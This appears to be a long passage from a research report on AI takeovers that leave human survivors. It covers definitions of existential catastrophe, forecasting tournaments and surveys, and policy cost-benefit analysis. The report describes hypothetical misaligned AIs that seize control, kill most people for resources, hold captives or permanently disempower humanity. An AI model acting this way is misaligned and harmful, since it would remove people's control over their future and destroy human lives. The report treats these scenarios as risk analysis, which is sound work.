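The chance of freedom matters most because it has the most room to rise. Even if the AI's mercy and the survivors' skills were certain, q would rise only from 3 to 5 per cent. If the future is worth a thousand times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, near-extinction at q = 0.03 is 97 per cent as bad as extinction. Parfit's ranking requires q to exceed one half. With the other estimates unchanged, the chance of freedom would have to be above 83 per cent.

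### How a remnant might become free

An AI might lose interest in controlling people. The philosopher Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI has a reason to control people only while it is strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. An AI that grew more powerful than that might leave people alone, especially if its aims were modest. But if it wanted as many resources as possible, it could take what people need to live without bothering to control them.

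The AI might also break down. Suppose that each year it has a small chance, b, of failing or otherwise losing control, and the remnant has a small chance, d, of dying out. If neither chance changes over time, then:

P(the remnant outlasts the AI's control) = b/(b + d)

A 5 per cent chance of freedom therefore means the remnant is 19 times as likely to die out in any year as the AI is to lose control. That could be true of a few hundred people hiding in the hills, but it seems pessimistic for people the AI feeds and protects. If the AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control each year, and the people in its care had a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out, they would have a 91 per cent chance of outlasting its control, though they would typically wait thousands of years for freedom.

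This is the best argument for hope about captives, but it assumes that the AI's annual chance of losing control stays the same. An AI that could repair and copy itself would probably become more secure. If that chance began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the AI would have only about an 18 per cent chance of ever losing control.

Captives could also be freed after they had lost the ability to feed themselves. People who had relied on machines for food for twenty generations would have to learn to farm immediately, with no experienced farmers to teach them. A longer captivity would give the AI more time to fail, but would leave its captives less able to rebuild if it did. A hidden village would keep its skills but may not last long enough to use them.

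### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

In this report so far, "existential catastrophe" has meant the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Philosophers define the term in several ways, and the differences matter more in cases where people survive under an AI's control than in cases of extinction.

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Nick Bostrom's best-known definition of an existential risk. Under that definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

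In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He divides these catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilization continues in a form with little or no value.

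Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, objects that "potential" is unclear. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still available, yet the takeover is surely a catastrophe of the relevant kind. Greaves therefore looks at expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is existential if it permanently removes a large fraction of the value that immediate, painless extinction, X, would remove:

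E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of how things turn out and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Leaving aside the deaths, a catastrophe with survivors is existential if they can expect to keep less than 10 per cent of the value that humanity's future had before, when α is 90 per cent, or less than half of it, when α is 50 per cent. The 3 per cent in the example is below both thresholds.

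The loss must be permanent, so a disaster of any size does not count as an existential catastrophe if things later return to normal. An AI that killed billions but broke down ten years later might not have caused one, provided the survivors were likely to recover.

### A comfortable population without power

Suppose that an AI takes over without killing many people. Billions of them live comfortably, but AIs make every important decision and always will.

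Bales distinguishes three ways in which people can lack power. They are dominated when someone has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated when they cannot build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchised when they have no influence over the direction of civilization. The comfortable population is disenfranchised but need not be incapacitated, since an AI might do no more than employ people and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies. Whether the AI dominates them is debatable. A basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consent and the coach acts for their good. But some philosophers think that people are dominated whenever someone could interfere with them illegitimately, even if nobody ever does.

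Ord's definition probably covers this case, although comfortable lives have more than "little or no value" and so would not be an obvious dystopia. He argues that permanently locking in the present state of civilization would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have achieved much more. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may be perfectly happy at the time but still lose most of what life could have offered. Bostrom's definition gives the same result if the lost development would have been much better than what people keep.

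On Greaves's definition, the answer depends on what people could have expected without the takeover. Suppose humanity's expected future was worth only four present centuries, as in Thorstad's simplest model. If an AI kept people comfortable for ten centuries, each worth half as much as the present one, they would get the equivalent of five present centuries. That is slightly more than they could have expected without the takeover, even though they would have lost their freedom. But if their expected future was worth a thousand present centuries, those five would be only half a per cent of it, and the takeover would easily count as an existential catastrophe. Someone pessimistic about humanity's future therefore has less reason to call a gentle takeover an existential catastrophe. Ord's reasoning about potential does not have this consequence, because humanity could have achieved great things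 even if it probably wouldn't have.

Comfort makes no difference for Sienicki and Sienicki, who count permanent disempowerment as existential however happy people are.

### Captives and people the AI ignores

The case is easier to classify if an AI keeps a few thousand people in enclosures. They would be dominated, incapacitated and disenfranchised, and Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would all call the catastrophe existential unless the captives had a good chance of escape. Ord and Greaves would still call it existential if that chance were 1 per cent.

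If the captives did escape and rebuild, whether the takeover counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the term is defined by expected or actual results. Greaves considers a definition by actual results reasonable but does not prefer it. Under that definition, the takeover would turn out never to have been an existential catastrophe, and nobody could have known this at the time. Greaves's own definition uses expected results, so the takeover would still count as one, followed by an equally large stroke of good fortune, which Greaves calls a "eucatastrophe".

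Survivors hiding from an AI that ignores them are the hardest case to judge. They run their own villages, so nobody actively dominates them, and their daily lives may be freer than the comfortable population's. But the AI has taken most of the world's resources, and the survivors cannot know what it would do if they built a power station.

Suppose the survivors have a 30 per cent chance of regaining the whole lost future and otherwise regain nothing. The catastrophe is existential if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. Under Ord's definition it probably isn't existential, since 30 per cent is more than a remote chance. Bostrom's word "drastic" could support either answer.

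The verdict can also depend on who is making it, because Greaves uses the probabilities that a particular person's evidence supports. She describes a dictatorship whose inner circle has used AI to make its rule permanent, while everybody else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. People in the hills could just as reasonably hope to rebuild, even if the AI had already decided to destroy any town larger than a thousand people. If they later discovered this, they would be learning of a catastrophe that had happened when the AI took control.

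| Situation | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but powerless | Existential if much better development is lost | Existential if humanity could have achieved much more | Existential only if people could have expected much more |
| A few thousand captives | Existential | Existential | Existential unless escape is fairly likely |
| Hidden and ignored | Unclear unless rebuilding is impossible | Existential only if recovery is at best a remote possibility | Depends on the chance of recovery and on α |

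Under all three definitions, an existential catastrophe can happen before extinction. When Ord estimates the risk from slow disasters such as climate change, he dates them by the point of no return, not the final outcome. If an AI took over and its captives died out 500 years later, the existential catastrophe might still have happened at the takeover.

### What survival is worth to the people who survive

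A definition that groups a comfortable population with a dead one can seem absurd. People who expected to be killed would be very relieved to learn that they would be allowed to live, raise children and see their friends. Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilization, and few of them think this makes their lives worthless.

Part of the disagreement is about ethics. Suppose an AI kills nobody but makes everyone's life half as good. This is half as bad as extinction on the simple person-affecting view, but more than 99 per cent as bad on the total view if humanity loses nearly all of a future worth a thousand centuries. The two views do not differ in this way about the few thousand captives, because almost everyone alive before the takeover is dead. For someone who cares mainly about existing people, how many the AI spares and how well they live therefore matter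 far more than whether humanity goes extinct.

*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates extinction risks from "stagnation risks", in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential. It argues that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction, but that the priority of preventing stagnation is a separate question. The distinction is useful for the comfortable population but works badly for the captives. An AI that killed all but 5,000 people would have caused only stagnation, even though nearly everyone would have died, just as in extinction.

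Greaves acknowledges that definitions based on the badness of extinction suit only people who think extinction is enormously bad. Others would need a different standard, though Greaves expects many of them would still regard a permanent, technologically enforced tyranny as an existential catastrophe. They would judge it by the misery of the people under it, so how well the AI ruled would matter more to them than the loss of a larger future.

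### Whether AIs could supply the lost value

Some of the future's value might survive if the AIs built a worthwhile civilization of their own. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents that people create. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. Bostrom likewise sees no reason to think that biological species is what matters.

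Greaves thinks that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, as long as the AIs are intelligent and sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that are good or bad for them. AIs that felt nothing might still create large numbers of other beings with good lives. If they did not, a universe full of machines might contain nothing of value. Ord gives the example of people deliberately replacing themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are.

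Let a be the share of the lost future's value that an AI civilization would supply. Suppose that if people recovered, they would regain the whole of that value. Then, using the earlier symbols:

Loss from extinction = D + (1 − a)F

Loss from near-extinction = 0.99D + (1 − q)(1 − a)F

| Value supplied by AIs (a) | Loss from extinction | Loss from near-extinction | Difference survivors make |
|---|---|---|---|
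| 0% | 1,001 | 970.99 | 30.01 |
| 90% | 101 | 97.99 | 3.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

These figures use D = 1, F = 1,000 and q = 0.03. If the AIs' civilization is valuable, both losses are smaller, and so is the difference that survivors make, because less of the future depends on them. The deaths still count in full. If the AIs' civilization was better than anything people would have built, a human recovery that displaced it would make things worse. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt this kind of accounting.

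A misaligned AI seems unlikely to make up for most of the lost value, since one that killed billions of people for their resources would have shown little regard for moral reasons. It could still have good experiences, but nobody knows how to tell whether it would.

An AI that spared people because it cared about them slightly might also be more likely to build something worthwhile. Finding survivors after a takeover would then be a good sign about the AI's values, but their survival would not itself make the AI's civilization valuable. If a few thousand people were instead rescued from an indifferent AI, the rescue would not make the AI care about people any more than it did before.

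Bales considers a future in which people keep the Earth and live well while AIs settle the rest of the galaxy. People would have no say in most of what happened, and Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. That depends partly on whether the AIs' civilization is morally good, and partly on whether morality demands that as many resources as possible go to good ends. In a society of people and AIs, it might even be just for the AIs to have more influence, if they had moral status and outnumbered people. Bales adds that this would not make it a good idea to create such a society.

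Even if some people survive, an existential catastrophe has therefore still occurred when the survivors will probably never be free, their lives under the AI preserve only a small part of the future that humanity could have expected, and the AIs add little value of their own. All of this would almost certainly be true if the survivors were a few thousand captives. It might not be true of a comfortable population if humanity's prospects were already poor, or of people in hiding if the AI was likely to fail while they still knew how to farm.

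## How forecasts and surveys count survivors

Forecasts of AI risk differ on whether a few thousand captives count as survivors. Some forecasters treat any population below 5,000 as extinct. Others combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, so their probability covers a future with a few thousand captives and also one in which billions of people live comfortably without power. Two people who expect the same future can therefore publish very different probabilities.

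### The tournament of 2022

The best-known attempt to forecast mass death and extinction separately is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mainly short-term ones about politics and economics. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

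FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, with the ratio of the two added:

| Group | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
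| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Almost anything that reduced the population below 5,000 would first kill a tenth of humanity, so the last column is roughly the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction. On this reading, the superforecasters implicitly expected about five in six AI catastrophes this century to leave more than 5,000 people alive, and the experts expected three in four.

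The discount was much larger for other dangers. The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4 per cent chance, nearly twice that of an AI catastrophe, but gave extinction from nuclear weapons only a 0.074 per cent chance. By these estimates, an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Even people who doubted that AI would kill billions seem to have thought that, if it did, it would be unusually likely to cause extinction.

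The ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts is weaker evidence about a small remnant than it appears, because a disaster that killed 10 per cent of today's population would leave about 7.5 billion people alive. Disasters of that size could account for most of the gap between the two forecasts, and disasters that kill 99 per cent for hardly any of it. Dividing one median by another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 10 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 1, 0.1 and 10 per cent respectively. The medians are 10 and 1 per cent, which suggests a ratio of a tenth, yet two of the three forecasters think half of all catastrophes would end in extinction.

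Forecasts on the public website Metaculus come closer to the question about a remnant, but they conflict. One at some point put the chance of extinction within 20 years at 22 per cent if the population fell below 400 million by 2100 from any cause, which would be a large discount for survivors. FRI's write-up also cites a Metaculus forecast of 1.9 per cent that AI kills more than 95 per cent of people by 2100, which would leave about 400 million. A later question from lbiii (2024), about extinction from AI with the 5,000 threshold, stood at 2 per cent. Taken literally, the last two figures imply no discount at all. Different people probably answered at different times, so the comparison is loose, but it does not support a confident figure.

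### Why participants expected more than 5,000 survivors

Perhaps the most common argument against extinction in the tournament was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 belong to peoples who avoid contact with the outside world. Even if everyone else died, half of those 10,000 would have to die too before the outcome counted as extinction. Another team compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate either because neither threatens it.

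These arguments do not cover changes to the whole planet, such as RAND's climate scenario. One team suggested that an AI might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding.

The threshold caused some confusion. One team wrote that humanity would survive the worst possible biological weapon if a single isolated tribe did. That is true if extinction means the death of every human, but under the tournament's rules, humanity would have counted as extinct if the tribe had 500 members.

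### The follow-up with sceptics and concerned experts

According to FRI's announcement of the tournament results, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, few participants changed their minds, although FRI paid them for persuading others. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an eight-week debate between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The researchers asked about existential catastrophe, which they defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. They also asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within five years.

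| Median forecast by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 63% | 12% |

The sceptics lowered their forecasts far more than the concerned group did to account for possible survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists four main reasons for the disagreement, one of which is whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The concerned group's forecast was 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but only 32 times theirs for the death of 60 per cent of humanity. A 32-fold difference is still large, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the dispute is about something more fundamental than whether a very small number of people would survive.

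Their definition also leaves out much of what the concerned group might fear. A world in which an AI permanently ruled two million captives and ran a booming economy would meet neither test for collapse. Greenblatt commented that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI.

The groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and included halved populations and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

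### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than they expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

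The experts may not be closer to the truth about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and FRI found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and views about long-run risk. Someone can also be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether it would hunt down the last survivors.

The participants' answers suggest that faster AI progress should raise estimates of extinction risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 if cheap AI could fully replace human labor by 2070, up from the 0.225 per cent they had given without that condition. The experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The superforecasters' conditional estimate also rose over a longer period, from 1 per cent by 2100 to 3 per cent by 2200.

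The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a newer panel in May and June 2026. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, if progress up to 2030 is slow. The figure is 10 per cent if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. These forecasts are much more recent than the tournament's, but they use the same low threshold for catastrophe, so they cannot show whether experts have changed their minds about survivors.

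### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

The largest survey of AI researchers does not separate the dead from the disempowered. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some of them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with three wordings for different groups:

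| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of 10 per cent or more for extinction or disempowerment. A respondent who gave 10 per cent might have meant 9 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for disempowerment, or the reverse. That distinction is lost when newspapers shorten the result to "half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction", as they easily can. If the whole 10 per cent came from AI takeovers, and Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be 2.5 per cent.

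The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome cannot be more likely through loss of control than through AI advances in general, yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered each version, but with more than 600 in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such framing effects count against the forecasts' accuracy. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the survey's framing.

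AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that results from the 2024 round should be out soon. The 2023 figures may therefore be out of date, like the tournament's.

People who work on these risks full time give higher numbers. In February 2026, before a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organizers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and answers ranged from 5 to 95. High answers were to be expected, because the organizers had invited people who already took the danger seriously.

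The comments are more useful than the median of 25 per cent because they show that specialists answering the same question were not all estimating the same event. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about. A third would not call an outcome disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

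### Comparing p(doom) figures

The problem is worse for p(doom), the informal term for someone's probability that AI leads to disaster, because often nobody has written down a question. Axios lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Even good guesses would be hard to compare unless each person said what they meant by doom.

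One person can also give different probabilities for different outcomes. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists Christiano's 20 per cent among probabilities of extinction, but it is his probability that most people die. He gives 22 per cent for an AI takeover. Either figure could accurately be quoted as his p(doom), although neither is his probability that nobody survives.

Comparing conditional with unconditional estimates causes similar mistakes. Greenblatt's 25 per cent estimate for extinction is conditional on an AI takeover. Someone who thought a takeover 40 per cent likely would have to multiply the two, giving 10 per cent, before comparing the result with Levin's unconditional 29 per cent.

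A reader who meets a new figure can ask:

- How many people could still be alive if the forecast came true?
- Does it include people who survive but permanently lose control over their future?
- By what date would it have to happen?
- What does the forecaster assume has already happened, such as rapid progress or a takeover?
- If the figure comes from a group, who was in it, and is the figure a median or a mean?

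Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was unusually clear by this standard because he specified the death of all humans within ten years.

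## Whether policy should treat 99 per cent like extinction

Governments have to act on forecasts that often do not distinguish extinction from a catastrophe with survivors. The distinction matters little if officials count only people now alive, because the last 1 per cent of deaths add almost nothing to the case for prevention. It matters more if they also count future generations or have to choose between precautions.

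### What prevention is worth to people now alive

American agencies already use the value of a statistical life to put a price on small changes in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation sets the official value for 2025 at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates as prices and incomes rise.

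Suppose a programme would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States. The programme would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, or 336,600 if the catastrophe would kill only 99 per cent of the population.

| | Everyone dies | 99 per cent die |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented | 340,000 | 336,600 |
| Value at $14.2 million each | $4.83 trillion | $4.78 trillion |

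The existence of survivors lowers the value of the programme by $48 billion, or 1 per cent. That reduction would change the government's decision only if the programme cost between $4.78 trillion and $4.83 trillion.

These sums come to $14,200 for every American, including children, and many families could not pay that at once. But a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points spread over ten years is one in 10,000 a year, about the size of change that agencies usually price.

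In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) develop this argument more fully. They think democratic governments cannot base their policy on the value of future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. They therefore start from the interests of living Americans.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17 per cent chance of one this century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

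Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of rivers and sewage for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, and discount the total by 7 per cent a year for ten years. The benefit is still $646 billion. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, it is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

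The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The claim seems plausible, but imagining these worlds isn't evidence for it. On their most cautious assumptions, the package must cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points to break even, which leaves some room for error but not much.

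The result is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because a package can pass the test even if one part of it is useless. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the itemized costs, and AI safety for at most $10 billion. Taken separately, though, $10 billion for AI safety would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000 to pay for itself on the same cautious assumptions.

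Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which could leave billions of people alive but powerless. Shulman and Thornley treat it as the risk of at least five billion deaths. If Greenblatt is right that an average takeover would kill about half of humanity, the mistake is small, because half of humanity is close to five billion people. If most takeovers would kill almost no one, reducing the risk would benefit living people much less.

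Some people would reject the whole method. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that ruin differs in kind from other harm because it lasts forever, so the harm is infinite and no finite gain can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument would treat the death of 99 per cent of people the same way as extinction if the survivors had any chance of never recovering, because the expected harm would also be infinite. It also gives officials no way to choose between a 10 per cent chance of ruin and a one in a billion chance.

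The American judge Richard Posner tried to count future generations without making them infinitely valuable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how he assessed a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. He valued each living person at $50,000, or $300 trillion in total, then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. With his figures, near-extinction is about 55 per cent as bad as extinction if survivors have a 90 per cent chance of recovery, and about 95 per cent as bad if they have a 10 per cent chance. Even a modest allowance for future lives can therefore make near-extinction much less bad than extinction, provided that survivors would probably recover. However, the doubling is arbitrary, and *The Black Hole Case* criticizes the analysis as fragile.

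### Why many precautions serve for both

Most ways of preventing extinction from AI also prevent near-extinction, because they stop a catastrophe before anyone knows how many people it would kill. A method that reliably made powerful AI pursue its developers' aims would prevent both. So would keeping AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, which Shulman and Thornley recommend.

Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that a policy based only on the interests of living people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations enormous weight. The most effective measures would already pass a cost-benefit test that counts only living people, and each further measure would reduce the risk by less. They illustrate this with invented numbers for an engineered disease. There is a 10 per cent chance of an outbreak and a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak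 becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from measures that protect against the same danger one after another. It does not show how quickly returns diminish across all precautions, and Shulman and Thornley say their graph of the overlap is not to scale. They also make an exception for refuges, which do little for most people now alive.

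Greenblatt reaches a similar practical conclusion in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He writes that people with typical views should not act very differently whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, or whether they think it has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. In all these cases humanity would lose control, and the future would probably be much worse.

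Greenblatt's conclusion follows easily for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, but it is less obvious for a government that counts only its living citizens. At the official value of a statistical life, cutting the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.2 trillion to Americans if a takeover would kill a quarter of them, and $4.3 trillion if it would kill nine tenths. The conclusion still holds for a safety programme that achieves this cut for $10 billion, which would be worth funding in either case. It fails for one costing $2 trillion, which would be worth funding only at the higher death toll.

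Greenblatt also mentions measures that would not stop a takeover in the long run but could reduce the number of deaths. Better defences against disease might save hundreds of millions of people from an AI's failed first attempt, even if a later attempt succeeded. The value of such measures depends heavily on how many people would otherwise die, so anyone deciding whether to fund them needs to settle the disagreement about fatalities.

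### How low the legal thresholds are

California's legislators have set the threshold for catastrophe so low that their law on the most advanced AI models would apply whether 99 or 100 per cent of people died. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading human control. Killing 99 per cent of humanity would mean about 160 million times as many deaths as the threshold.

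Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

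The European Union's threshold is lower still. Its AI Act counts an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one person's death as a "serious incident" (DLA Piper, 2025). For general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, the deadline for reporting a death is ten days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A threshold only determines when a duty begins. It does not imply that legislators consider 51 deaths as bad as eight billion, just as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour does not imply that 31 is as dangerous as 100. SB 53 allows companies to set several tiers of danger, so a company could take stronger precautions against a model that might kill billions. But the law does not require companies to distinguish a catastrophe that leaves survivors from one that kills everyone.

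The California definition has a more serious gap for outcomes that kill nobody. People might gradually lose control to AI systems without any single incident, deaths or property damage. Most definitions of existential catastrophe could include that outcome, but California's legal definition of catastrophic risk probably would not.

### Dividing a limited budget

Human extinction and the death of 99 per cent of people can both justify strong action, but not necessarily the same action. When a government considers a single cheap programme against either danger, it only has to decide whether the benefit exceeds the cost, which may be true for both even if one is ten times worse. But to divide a fixed budget between them, it has to know how much worse one is than the other.

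Imagine two programmes that cost the same. One cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 points, and the other cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people by 0.2 points. Using the earlier method, and assuming where the future counts that it is worth 1,000 times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, the better choice is as follows:

| What the government counts | Better programme | How many times better |
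|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | Preventing 99 per cent deaths | 2 |
| The future too, with a 90% chance of recovery | Preventing extinction | 5 |
| The future too, with a 10% chance of recovery | Preventing 99 per cent deaths | 1.8 |

The choice depends on whether survivors would recover as well as on the ethical view. Even a government that cares enormously about future generations should prefer the second programme if survivors would probably never recover.

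Giving the future this much weight also removes any practical limit on spending. By the earlier American calculation, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $4.8 quadrillion. The same cut in the chance of 99 per cent deaths would be worth about $490 trillion if survivors had a 90 per cent chance of recovery. Both figures exceed the world's annual output. Shulman and Thornley write that such a policy might involve paying researchers to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, cutting pensions and medical care, and training people to live permanently in sealed colonies. They think voters would remove any government that tried it. They are probably right, but this only limits what governments can do and does not show that the future matters less.

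### Refuges, food and stored knowledge

The difference between 99 and 100 per cent of people dying matters most for precautions that help only once almost everyone is dead. The clearest example is refuges, which are large, well-supplied shelters whose occupants would survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods", meaning they improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people now alive.

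Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not support refuges, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a refuge for 10,000 people costs $1.65 billion a year, or $16.5 billion over a decade. If the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade is 1.85 per cent, and the refuge saves everyone inside, it saves 185 lives in expectation. At the official value of a statistical life, these are worth $2.6 billion, about a sixth of the cost.

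Shulman and Thornley propose another way to fund refuges, in which governments count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. American officials have already done this in some cases. The Department of Justice, for example, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

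They are optimistic that people's willingness to pay could grow, partly because of the experiments by Schubert and colleagues. Later experiments by Coleman and colleagues are less encouraging, but $5 a year is still a small amount to ask.

Money for a refuge would be well spent only if the catastrophe were severe enough that survivors outside could not recover without help, but mild enough that the people inside lived. Another 10,000 survivors would add little if 83 million people survived elsewhere, but 10,000 trained people in one place could greatly improve humanity's chances if the only other survivors were 5,000 scattered people.

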